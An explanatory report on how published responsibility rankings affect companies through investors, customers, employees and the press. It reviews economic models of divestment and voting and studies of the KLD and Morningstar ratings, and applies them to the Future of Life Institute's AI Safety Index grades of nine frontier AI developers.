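# How responsibility rankings affect companies through investors, customers, employees and the press, and which of these channels reach frontier AI developers

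## Responsibility rankings, their audiences and the AI developers they grade

A responsibility ranking is a published comparison of how responsibly companies behave, given as scores, grades or places. Some cover a single issue, such as pollution or factory safety, and others combine many issues into one mark. A comparison that scores companies without putting them in order is usually called a rating, though any reader can turn it into a ranking by sorting the scores. Commercial agencies sell their ratings to investors, while campaign groups, magazines and university centres mostly give theirs away.

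Responsibility rankings are not binding, and a company that ranks last pays no fine and loses no label. By contrast, a regulator or court can punish a company that breaks the law. Certification is usually voluntary, but a company that fails an audit against the written standard may not use the label. A low rank affects a company only if somebody it depends on reacts to the grade, or if its own managers mind it.

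The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's summary says that competition may reward profit over safety, and that the institute hopes to counter this by making safety practices comparable and so "creating reputational pressure". The summary mentions policymakers and the public as readers, but does not say who would apply the pressure or how a poor reputation would become a reason to act.

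### Four channels

A channel is a group outside management through which a ranking can help or harm a company. The four channels considered here are investors, customers, employees and the press.

Investors supply money and, if they hold voting shares, have some say in who runs the company. A teachers' pension fund, for example, might sell its shares in a mining company after the company drops to the bottom of a safety ranking. Customers supply revenue, and a shopper who reads a magazine's grades for coffee brands might buy a different brand. Employees supply labour, and an engineering graduate with two job offers might take the lower-paid one because the other employer ranks badly.

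Journalists bring rankings to the attention of people who can act on them. For example, a local newspaper might report that the town's largest factory came last in a ranking of polluters, prompting the mayor, who would never have read the ranking, to call the plant manager. A headline can also embarrass a chief executive directly.

Investors, customers and employees can respond to a low grade in two ways. They can leave by selling their shares, buying elsewhere or resigning, which researchers call exit. Or they can stay and press for change through votes, private talks or protest, which is called voice. The two may conflict, since a fund that has sold its shares no longer has a vote.

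### From publication to changed conduct

Whichever channel a ranking takes, five things have to happen in turn:

1. The audience sees the ranking.
2. The audience believes it.
3. The audience acts on it.
4. The action costs or benefits the company.
5. The company changes its conduct, and not only its paperwork.

The coffee shopper may never see the magazine. She may see it and suspect that the publisher favours one brand, or trust it and still buy the cheaper packet. If she switches, the company won't notice unless many others switch too. A company that notices can respond by writing a sourcing policy that earns it a better grade next year without changing anything on the farms.

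Because each step depends on the ones before it, moderate odds at every step give poor odds overall. For illustration, if each of the five steps succeeds half the time once the previous one has succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about 3% of the time. At 80% a step, it succeeds about a third of the time. Evidence that people read a ranking, or even that they say they would act on it, therefore does not by itself show that the ranking changes companies.

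Managers can react to a ranking before any audience does, because they expect trouble or dislike losing to a rival. A ranking may therefore change a company's behavior even if no investor sells a share and no customer leaves. This makes a ranking's effect harder to identify, since a company that improves after a bad grade may have been responding to the grade, to a new law or to an embarrassing accident.

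### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the main attempt to apply this kind of pressure to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It has appeared in four editions since 2024. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies (Future of Life Institute, 2025), the December 2025 edition covered eight (Fortune, 2025), and the Summer 2026 edition covers nine.

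The full report of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how the grades come about. The institute chose companies by the strength of their models on Arena, a public leaderboard, by their continued investment in new systems and by region, so that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Its staff then gathered evidence, up to 3 June 2026, on 37 indicators in six domains:

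- Risk assessment (6 indicators): whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test them.
- Current harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4): the company's published rules for identifying and containing severe risks.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling systems that could match or exceed human abilities.
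- Governance and accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): openness about models, incidents and lobbying.

Most of the evidence was public. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each reviewer graded only the domains they had expertise in and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. The reviewers graded against an absolute standard, so all nine companies could in principle have done well.

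Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety was the weakest domain, where Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

The letter grades are coarser than the scores behind them. On the American scale that the institute uses, a C+ begins at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7. OpenAI scored 2.28, missing a C+ by 0.02, and Anthropic scored 2.66, missing a B- by 0.04. With only seven reviewers, and fewer in some domains, one reviewer's change of mind could move a company across such a line. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral, which scored 0.33, is much larger.

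Investors and corporate buyers have some reason to trust the grades, because the reviewers are independent of the companies and the institute publishes the evidence it gave them, though it keeps their individual marks confidential. But the institute also has a cause. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and a reader who thinks that call mistaken has grounds to discount part of the result. The grades also do not measure whether a given product is safe to use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business technology readers, warned that the scores "are not certifications" of how individual models perform in production.

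The fifth step of the chain, whether companies change their conduct or only their paperwork, is a harder problem. The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies report and must assume official reports are truthful, and that poor disclosure and poor practice are difficult to tell apart from outside. For instance, it cannot see what a company spends on protecting its model weights, the files that hold a trained model, from theft. Mistral's grade for information sharing is a D-, worth 0.7 points. By a rough calculation, if it matched Anthropic's B+ in that domain alone, worth 3.3, its overall score would rise by about 0.43, to 0.76, and its overall grade would rise from F to D-. Some of that rise would reflect better conduct, such as telling a government about a serious incident. Much of it would come from publishing documents and filling in forms, and one of the domain's ten indicators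 is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

Other scorecards include the research nonprofit SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's project AI Lab Watch, which he last updated in September 2025. They are not fully independent checks on the Index, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for one domain and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for another, although its own reviewers do all the scoring.

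### Who owns the nine developers and who buys from them

Which channels a grade can travel through depends on who finances a developer and who pays for its products.

| Developer | Grade (score) | Owner | Status, December 2026 | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Founders, Amazon, Google, other shareholders | Listed, Nasdaq | Businesses and software developers |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Microsoft, SoftBank, Nvidia, other investors | Private | ChatGPT's users; businesses |
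| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Alphabet | Parent listed, Nasdaq | Google's users, advertisers and cloud clients |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Its shareholders | Listed, Nasdaq | Advertisers; users of its apps |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Shareholders, with Alibaba, Tencent and local government funds among its backers | Listed, Hong Kong | Software developers and businesses |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Alibaba Group | Parent listed, Hong Kong and New York | Businesses that rent computing |
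| xAI | F (0.65) | SpaceX | Parent listed, Nasdaq | Users of the Grok chatbot and of X |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Its founder and his hedge fund, High-Flyer | Private (no listing reported) | Chatbot users; software developers |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Founders, ASML, Samsung, other investors | Private | Large European businesses |

Six of the nine are listed companies or belong to one, and three of those six listed only in 2026. Z.ai was the first of the three, under its older name Zhipu, and began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January, according to Lv's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (2026). Its monthly return on share capital, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (Z.AI Co., 2026), filed on 4 December, lists about 263 million shares as traded in Hong Kong and about 225 million as unlisted. SpaceX took over xAI in February, according to Income Magazine's *SpaceX a încheiat prima sa zi de tranzacţionare*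 (2026), and listed on 12 June. Anthropic followed on 19 November. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called it the world's first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is correct only if neither Z.ai nor SpaceX counts as a frontier AI company.

OpenAI is not yet publicly traded, but a listing is expected as early as 2027, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported. Mistral's finance chief thinks a listing is possible eventually but said in September that no talks were under way, according to Realtid's *Miljardregn över europeiska AI-jätten när svenska EQT kliver in*.

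Most AI developers are therefore no longer shielded from shareholder pressure by being private. But founders can still control a listed company. Elon Musk holds roughly 85% of the votes at SpaceX, according to KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026), and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes there, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company with ample capital may also have little reason to fear losing an investor. Private ownership, founder control and ample capital are separate obstacles to investor pressure, and a developer can have any combination of them.

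AI developers' customers differ as much as their owners do. Mistral says that more than 125 enterprises use its technology, including Airbus and HSBC, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. Companies that large can ask a supplier about a failing grade before they sign a contract. OpenAI also sells to large firms, including Morgan Stanley, but Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put its monthly users at 800 million in late 2025, and the company would notice hardly any of them leaving individually.

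The mix can also shift faster than a twice-yearly index can follow. Z.ai, then called Knowledge Atlas Technology, earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. In the first half of 2026, 86.5% of its revenue came from pay-per-use online access, according to *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (Z.AI Co., 2026). A publisher hoping to reach Z.ai through its customers would have looked to Chinese institutions in 2025, but by August 2026 the company counted more than 7.4 million business and developer users on its online platform.

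Some organisations belong to more than one channel. The chip-machine maker ASML bought 11% of Mistral in 2025 and is also a customer, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Alibaba backs Z.ai but also competes with it through its cloud business, and their Index scores differ by 0.01 points. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic and is one of its closest rivals, so a bad grade for Anthropic would hurt Google's investment but might help Google's sales.

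## What economic models say about pressure from investors, customers and employees

Economists have modeled what happens when some of a company's investors, customers or employees refuse to deal with it. Most of these models assume that everyone already knows which companies behave badly, so they leave out the first two steps of the chain, in which an audience sees a ranking and believes it. In these models, whether the refusal costs the company enough to make it change its conduct depends largely on how easily it can replace the people who leave.

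### Selling shares

When one investor sells a share to another, the company neither gains nor loses money, but the sale can still affect the company through the share price. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) built the first formal model of this effect in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*. In the model, "green" investors refuse to hold shares in polluting companies, so the other investors must hold all of those shares.

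Investors who buy more of a company's shares take on more of its risk. If ten investors each own a tenth of a chemical plant and three sell their shares to the other seven, each of the seven then owns a seventh and would lose 43% more if the plant burned down. They will accept the extra risk only at a lower share price. A lower price for the same expected profit means a higher cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require for financing a company. Some projects worth undertaking when investors require 8% a year are not worth it at 9%.

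A polluting company can win the green investors back by paying a one-off cost for cleaner technology. It does so if the technology costs less than the company loses from its higher cost of capital. The more money green investors control, the stronger this incentive becomes. With the values that Heinkel and colleagues thought realistic, no company reforms until green investors control more than 20% of all invested money. Their actual share was at most 10%, according to the evidence available in 2001.

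### Why the price barely moves

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reached a more pessimistic result. They compare a market in which nobody shuns any company with one in which some investors refuse to hold "dirty" companies and hold only "clean" ones. In slides with the same title, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) give a formula for how much the refusal raises the cost of capital of dirty companies relative to clean ones:

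**Change in the gap ≈ MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)**

- **MRP** is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors require for holding shares instead of a riskless asset. Its historical value is about 6%.
- **V_D** is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's total value. Berk and van Binsbergen count as dirty the American companies that the index provider FTSE leaves out of its responsibility index, FTSE4Good. These make up 27% of the market.
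- **γ** is the share of wealth that belongs to investors who shun dirty companies. They set it at 2%, the share of mutual fund money in funds that select companies on environmental and social grounds. The fraction γ/(1 − γ) compares this wealth with the wealth of everyone left to buy the shares.
- **ρ** is the correlation between the returns of dirty and clean companies, which was 0.93 over five years. The term 1 − ρ² is the part of the dirty companies' ups and downs that clean companies do not share.

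With these numbers, the formula gives 6% × 27% × 0.0204 × 0.135, or about 0.0045%. That is less than half a basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point). Berk and van Binsbergen report it as 0.44 basis points. Suppose a company has raised $1 billion from investors who require 8% a year, or $80 million. Even if the whole change fell on this company, its investors would require about $80.044 million.

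The result is so small because of the last two terms. For every $2 held by investors who refuse to own shares in dirty companies, other investors have $98 available to buy those shares. Dirty and clean shares also rise and fall almost together, so an investor who swaps clean shares for dirty ones takes on little new risk and needs only a tiny discount.

Other assumptions raise the figure, but not by much. Industry groups that promote responsible investing have put γ as high as 33%, which gives 10.6 basis points. If only companies that no socially conscious fund holds count as dirty, the correlation falls to 0.8 and the formula gives 0.79 basis points. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, an interview about an earlier version of the work, gives 0.35 basis points for the main estimate and 8 using the industry's figure for γ. Berk and van Binsbergen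 conclude that socially responsible investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect; at 80%, the formula gives roughly 88 basis points. They also found no price effect distinguishable from zero when companies entered or left the FTSE4Good index.

This threshold is much higher than the 20% in the older model, but the two measure different things. Heinkel and colleagues asked when the first company would find reform worth its assumed cost, while Berk and van Binsbergen asked when the cost of capital would change enough to affect investment decisions in general.

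A ranking that leads investors to shun one or two companies has an even weaker effect than the formula suggests for shunning a quarter of the market, because V_D is tiny and other investors can absorb the shares with hardly any change to their portfolios. The exception is when those companies' shares move very differently from everyone else's.

Berk and van Binsbergen point out that selling also transfers shares to people who probably care less about the company's conduct and so are less likely to press for reform. They suggest that investors would do better to finance worthwhile but unprofitable projects that ordinary investors would reject, or to buy shares in a badly behaved company and vote for reform.

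### Why voting can succeed where selling fails

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with shareholder voting in a single model. Each company causes harm worth h, which it can prevent by paying d. Society gains from prevention if h is larger than d. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. A purely selfish investor has a λ of 0, and one with a λ of 0.01 would give up $1 if it brought other people more than $100.

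Suppose the shareholders hold a binding vote on whether their company should prevent the harm. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company votes yes if

**λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d**

The right side is the shareholder's own loss. The left side is the weight this shareholder gives to other people, multiplied by the benefit to them after subtracting what the other shareholders pay. Someone with a very small stake loses almost nothing, so even a slight concern for others is enough for a yes vote whenever h exceeds d.

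Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 released a toxic substance called PFOA into the Ohio River instead of burning it. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented $350 million in harm, according to an earlier study based on court documents. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so burning would have cost them $3.8 million and brought everyone else a net gain of about $335 million. A family with a λ below about 0.01 would have preferred pollution. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision. By contrast, burning would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market 19 cents, for a social gain of $331 million.

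For the same small investor, selling achieves much less relative to what it costs. The model assumes that managers want to maximise the share price. If a fraction μ (mu) of investors hold only clean companies, the market value of a company that stays dirty falls by μ × d. This is less than the full cost of cleaning up, because selfish investors buy the shares as they get cheaper. Some companies become clean, but the fraction that do is smaller than the fraction of investors who sold. The sellers earn less, because clean companies make lower profits and their shares cost as much as those of dirty companies.

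Each investor must therefore decide whether a small effect on pollution is worth a personal loss. If even the most altruistic investor's λ × h is below three quarters of d, nobody sells and no company cleans up. If λ × h is below that threshold for only some investors, selling never gets every company to clean up. In the DuPont example, selling would require investors to give up 19 cents for a social gain of $4.70, while a vote would only require them to be willing to give up 19 cents for a gain of $331 million.

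A vote works better because it binds everyone. Like a tax, it makes all shareholders pay their part, including those who voted no, so nobody can profit by buying what the altruists gave up. The advantage disappears if most shareholders are selfish:

| Situation | Result of voting | Result of selling |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention is worth its cost; most investors care slightly about others | Every company reforms | Every company reforms only if all investors care substantially |
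| Prevention is worth its cost; most investors are selfish | No company reforms | Some companies may reform, but never all |
| Prevention costs more than the harm | No company reforms | Some companies may reform, at a net loss to society |

The result for voting depends on several assumptions that often fail in practice. The vote must be binding, but American shareholder proposals usually are not. Shareholders must vote as though their own vote could decide the outcome, and must know both the harm and the cost of preventing it. They must also weigh the cost to others, because investors who look only at the harm will vote for prevention even when it is wasteful.

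Somebody also has to put the question on the ballot. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a fund could do so and charge its investors. If a proposal costs $1 million in the DuPont example, only investors with a λ above 0.003 would pay for it. Funds hold most shares on other people's behalf, so they must find out what those people want and vote accordingly. Even after a successful vote, a selfish buyer could take over the company and reverse the decision, though American companies now have strong defences against takeovers that their shareholders oppose.

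The effect of shareholder pressure depends as much on who holds the votes as on investors' attitudes. Broccardo and colleagues note that founders who expect such pressure may give themselves shares with extra votes. Musk controls SpaceX, so other shareholders cannot outvote him, however altruistic they are.

The model also assumes that altruistic investors act to achieve results. *Sustainable Investing* (Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2024), a review of the research, concludes that investors' moral preferences are largely not about consequences. An investor who doesn't want to own a tobacco company will sell even if the sale achieves nothing, so selling may be more common than Broccardo and colleagues predict. But such an investor may have little interest in voting to make the company slightly better.

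### Arguments for selling

One defence of selling is that a small change in the cost of capital can accompany a large change in conduct. In the model in *Stochastic Social Preferences* (Dangl, Halling and colleagues, 2025), companies alter their investments as investors' tastes change. If investors lose interest in coal and coal companies respond by building wind farms, fewer coal assets remain for reluctant investors to hold, so the price of those assets needs to fall very little. This makes a small price effect weaker evidence of a small effect on conduct, but it doesn't prove that conduct has changed in any particular case. In the model, unpredictable tastes also delay the shift to cleaner production.

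Investors can also reward improvement instead of excluding a whole industry. They usually do this by tilting, which *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) describes as moving part of a portfolio from more harmful companies to less harmful ones. If a fund refuses to own any oil company, the cleanest one gains nothing from being cleaner than the rest. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) cites Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, who argued in 2022 that investors may do better to hold a company in a harmful industry if it has taken steps to improve. A ranking within an industry gives investors the information to do this. However, the reward works through the share price, as does any threat to sell that an investor might make in private talks, so both are weak if the price barely moves.

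In the model of Broccardo and colleagues, each investor who sells makes the next sale more effective. A sale by a large and visible investor, such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund, can persuade the others to follow, but only if some investors care enough.

Broccardo and colleagues also concede that their model leaves out publicity. A shareholder vote makes news at most twice, when the company announces it and when it counts the votes. A campaign to sell can make news each time a famous person or institution joins, and may change the opinions that the model treats as fixed. A determined minority therefore gains influence that it could never have in a vote, whether or not its cause is good.

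Most of these models describe shares that trade on a stock exchange. A review that Broccardo and colleagues cite found that selling such shares has little or no lasting effect on their prices, but that withdrawing from other kinds of assets can affect valuations and the cost of capital. Private companies may therefore be more exposed to investors withdrawing than listed ones, since they raise money directly from a limited number of backers, but only if those backers are hard to replace. Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to step in whenever a project is profitable.

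### What customers pay extra and employees forgo

Customers and employees affect a company's revenue and costs directly. Economists measure how much they care about a company's conduct by the compensating difference, the extra price a buyer will pay or the wages a worker will forgo to deal with a responsible company. If an engineer turns down $150,000 a year from a badly ranked employer and accepts $140,000 from a well-ranked one for otherwise identical work, the better conduct is worth at least $10,000 a year to her.

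An engineer's preference for a better-ranked employer does not necessarily cost the badly ranked one anything. If the badly ranked employer needs 100 engineers and 500 equally good ones don't care about the ranking, it can fill every post at the normal wage. It has to pay more only when it runs out of indifferent applicants. The same is true of a shop with plenty of indifferent customers. Average attitudes in a survey are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a bad ranking, which depends on whether the company can find enough people who don't mind.

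Broccardo and colleagues extend their model to customers who boycott dirty products. If both kinds of company stay in business, clean products sell at a premium that exactly covers the extra cost of making them, because otherwise companies would switch to whichever kind was more profitable. As with shares, the effect of the boycott is less than proportional. Sales of dirty products fall by less than the amount boycotters stop buying, because indifferent customers buy more once the price drops.

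The price must fall further when other people are less willing to buy what the boycotters leave. An investor will buy extra shares for a tiny discount, but a household that owns a washing machine won't buy a second one just because the price drops by 1%. When shares are very easy to substitute for one another, a campaigner who can persuade the same proportion of investors or customers does better to approach customers. Outside that extreme case, Broccardo and colleagues find no simple rule for which group to approach.

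Boycotts also depend on whether supporters stay committed. Once a company has reformed, they may return to cheaper dirty products, and a company that expects this has less reason to reform. Large buyers' purchases are easier to check than individual shoppers'. For example, the consumer goods company Unilever announced in 2020 that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter in the United States for the rest of the year.

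Refusing to work for a company has similar effects. Employees who don't mind its conduct take the jobs, at higher pay than clean companies offer. Broccardo and colleagues expect refusing to work better than a consumer boycott when workers are harder to replace than customers, especially if the workers have rare qualifications. If one employer dominates a field and enough specialists refuse to join it, reform may cost the employer less than hiring from the smaller pool. The specialists can then take the jobs at full pay, and may lose nothing by having refused.

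### When reform pays

These conditions can be combined in one inequality. For a company that cares only about profit, reform pays if

**size of audience × share informed × share of those who act × loss per actor > cost of improving**

The loss per actor is what the company still loses once it has replaced the investor, customer or employee who left. In an invented example, a maker of outdoor jackets comes last in a ranking of factory safety, and proper fire exits would cost it $500,000 a year. It has 400,000 customers, and 10% of them hear about the ranking. Of those, 5% switch to another brand, and the company loses $40 a year in profit on each. It therefore loses 2,000 customers and $80,000 a year, so installing the fire exits would cost more than it saves.

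The company also employs 300 designers and engineers. Because they follow news about their employer, 60% hear about the ranking, and 5% of those who hear resign within the year. Replacing each one costs $70,000 in recruitment and lost work. The nine resignations therefore cost the company $630,000, more than the cost of the fire exits. A small audience can have more influence than a large one if its members are well informed and hard to replace.

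The loss per actor is close to zero when investors sell. If the jacket maker had raised $1 billion, Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate implies that selling would increase the return its investors require by at most about $44,000 a year. Shareholders who win a binding vote can order the company to install fire exits even if its profits fall, so the inequality doesn't need to hold for them.

The inequality also assumes that only real improvement stops the loss. If a $20,000 safety policy that exists only on paper would satisfy the engineers, the jacket maker has no financial reason to spend $500,000 on real improvement.

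### Reactivity

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined how managers themselves respond to rankings, using American law schools and the yearly *U.S. News & World Report* ranking as their example. They call it reactivity when people change their behavior because somebody is measuring them.

They describe two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. The ranking relied partly on a survey of schools' reputations, and respondents who knew little about a school could fall back on its previous rank. A dean therefore had reason to fear that even an undeserved drop would lead to a real decline. Commensuration means expressing different qualities in a common number. Once a single list included every school, small differences between them became visible and seemed important.

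The schools responded by moving money towards whatever the ranking counted, for example by offering scholarships to applicants with high test scores. Staff took on new work, including tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs. Some schools gamed the measure by admitting weaker applicants as part-time students, whose test scores the ranking then left out.

Expecting trouble can be enough to make a company act. If the jacket maker's chief executive sees a 20% chance that the ranking will cost the company a contract worth $3 million a year in profit, the expected loss is $600,000 a year, and the fire exits are worth the money even if the contract is never in danger. Managers may also dislike being last and spend the company's money to avoid it. Broccardo and colleagues cite research showing that successful boycotts mostly damage a company's reputation in the media rather than its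 sales, which is consistent with either motive.

The law schools are an imperfect guide to companies, because applicants did read the magazine and the deans' fears were reasonable. The study doesn't show that managers would respond the same way to a ranking that their customers, employees and investors ignore. Managers may also become less afraid of low grades after receiving several without losing any business.

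## Natural experiments: what changed when companies were rated

Badly rated companies usually differ from well-rated ones in many ways besides the rating. A paper mill pollutes more than a software company whether or not anyone rates them. To measure the effect of the rating itself, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event causes some companies to be rated but not other, similar ones.

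Several of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose newly rated factories cut their yearly pollution from 100 tonnes to 70, while unrated factories cut theirs from 100 to 90 over the same period. The unrated factories' cut of 10 tonnes presumably reflects things that affected everyone, such as new technology, so the estimated effect of the rating is the other 20 tonnes of the rated factories' cut. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rating.

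### Polluters rated for the first time

One such event occurred when KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency that rated companies for socially responsible investors, expanded its coverage. Until 2001 it mainly rated the large companies in the S&P 500 stock index. It extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest listed American companies in 2001 and to the next 2,000 in 2003. KLD added companies because of their size, not their conduct, and they had no say in whether they were rated.

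*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used this expansion to study the effect of environmental ratings. An earlier draft, *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007), followed 653 companies from 1999 to 2004. KLD noted up to seven environmental strengths, such as recycling, and up to seven concerns, such as hazardous waste. Chatterji and Toffel called a rating poor if it contained at least one concern and no strengths. They tracked how many pounds of toxic chemicals each company reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and how many penalties it received for breaking environmental law.

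After a poor first rating, companies' toxic emissions fell by roughly 47% relative to those of companies that KLD never rated, and their rate of penalties fell by roughly 43%. Companies with good or mixed ratings improved less.

The response came from companies that could improve cheaply. Chatterji and Toffel split the sample by how much each company emitted per dollar of sales before the expansion. Among companies dirtier than their industry's median, those with poor ratings cut their emissions by about 52% relative to unrated companies. Ratings had no detectable effect among cleaner companies.

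Much of the available improvement was simple. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) gives examples from EPA reports. An electrical equipment maker reduced its copper emissions by cutting wire more precisely, and a chemical company had shift supervisors check for leaks every four hours. Ratings might have achieved much less if companies had needed a new kind of factory to improve.

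In the published article, Chatterji and Toffel also expected a stronger response from companies with more to gain by improving. A polluter in a heavily regulated industry, for example, may fear that a bad rating will attract inspectors as well as put off investors.

The percentages are less reliable than they appear because Chatterji and Toffel analysed the logarithm of emissions plus one pound. They did this because a few companies emit vastly more than the rest. On that scale, a cut from 1,000 pounds to zero counts ten times as much as a cut from a million pounds to half a million, though the second cut prevents 500 times as much pollution.

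Chance may also explain part of the fall. KLD counted substantial emissions as a concern, so a company was more likely to get a poor rating after an unusually dirty year, and its emissions would probably have fallen the next year anyway. The same applies to penalties, because KLD also counted regulatory problems as a concern. Chatterji and Toffel checked that emissions in the groups had followed similar trends before the expansion, but their data began in 1999, so the check covered only one year's change.

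They also did not observe who, if anyone, pressured the companies. They mention that the pension manager TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of Coca-Cola shares after KLD downgraded the company in 2006, so at least one large investor acted on the ratings. But they did not test whether the companies that cleaned up had lost investors, feared losing them, or simply disliked the bad rating.

### Companies with rated competitors

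A rating might also affect companies that never receive one. Sharkey and Bromley followed 252 companies through the same KLD expansion, from 2000 to 2004. They identified each company's competitors by comparing the product descriptions in annual filings, then tested whether its emissions fell as KLD rated more of those competitors.

On average, rated companies cut their emissions further when more of their competitors were rated, while unrated companies did not respond. However, emissions did fall at unrated companies in heavily regulated industries such as mining, paper, chemicals and metals. In Chicago Booth Review (2015), Sharkey suggested that these companies did not want to be left behind. They may also have expected KLD to rate them next.

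Companies with poor ratings responded to rated competitors only if they faced heavy regulation or strong competition. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that ratings complement regulation and competition but cannot reliably replace either.

The size of the estimated effect is hard to believe. Each extra percentage point of rated competitors was associated with 6.6% lower emissions, so ten extra points would nearly halve a company's pollution. One possible reason is that KLD expanded in two waves, which raised the share of rated competitors for many companies at once. Sharkey and Bromley therefore could not estimate a separate effect for each year and allowed only for a steady yearly decline. They accounted for each company's sales and workforce, but the impact of another event in those years, such as the 2001 recession, could still be mistaken for an effect of the ratings.

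Sharkey and Bromley also disagree with Chatterji and Toffel about which companies respond, although both studies used the same rater and the same pollution records. In Sharkey and Bromley's data, companies with good or neutral ratings cut their emissions about as much as those with poor ones. If they are right, companies respond to being watched, and a publisher gains by grading more of them. But if companies respond to being shamed, as Chatterji and Toffel's findings would imply, a publisher that gives nobody a bad grade achieves little.

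Both studies use emissions that companies report themselves, so a company could have improved its figures by misreporting them, though it would have risked a fine. Sharkey and Bromley found that the cuts were no smaller among companies headquartered in states that inspect often, where misreporting is riskier. This is indirect evidence against misreporting, since a company's factories may be in other states and the inspection data are from 2009.

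### Generous companies that gave less

A good rating can also make a company's conduct worse. *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (Lewis and Carlos, 2022) studies the early 1990s, when KLD issued its first ratings. KLD rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits to charity. The sample contained 379 companies, according to BYU Marriott (2022), the business school where Lewis and Carlos work.

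After KLD rated them as generous, companies cut their giving by about 25%, from an average of more than 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Companies below the threshold for that rating, which KLD had hoped to encourage, did not respond. Lewis and Carlos report these figures in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They argue that the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the companies rated generous had given more than the others for many years before the rating existed.

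Lewis and Carlos attribute this result to how investors viewed a good rating. Most investors at the time thought a company's only job was to earn money for its shareholders, so a reputation for generosity could suggest that managers were giving shareholders' money away. Financial analysts and institutional investors did penalise companies with good ratings, though slowly, and Lewis and Carlos think managers expected this.

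The results also fit a simpler explanation, that companies wanted to be rated as generous but saw no reason to give more than the rating required. Giving settled at about 1.5%, which was KLD's threshold. However, Lewis and Carlos found larger cuts where the conflict between philanthropy and shareholders' interests was more visible, which supports their own account.

BYU Marriott reported that the researchers do not expect the same fall today, because attitudes to corporate giving have changed. They do expect good ratings to backfire on issues that are still contested. If some investors in an AI developer see safety work as a costly delay, its managers might prefer a middling safety grade to a high one.

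### Fund investors and the Morningstar globes

In March 2016 the investment research company Morningstar began to display a sustainability rating of one to five globes for more than 20,000 mutual funds, which together held over $8 trillion. A mutual fund pools many people's money to buy shares. Morningstar scored each fund from the scores of the companies it held, then gave the best 10% in each category of funds five globes and the worst 10% one globe. The funds' holdings and the companies' scores were already available, so the rating only made existing information easy to see.

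Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, compared the money flowing into and out of these funds before and after the launch. The groups had attracted similar flows beforehand. Over the next 11 months, five-globe funds gained about 4% of their size and one-globe funds lost about 6%. The rating brought $24–32 billion into five-globe funds and drove $12–15 billion out of one-globe funds.

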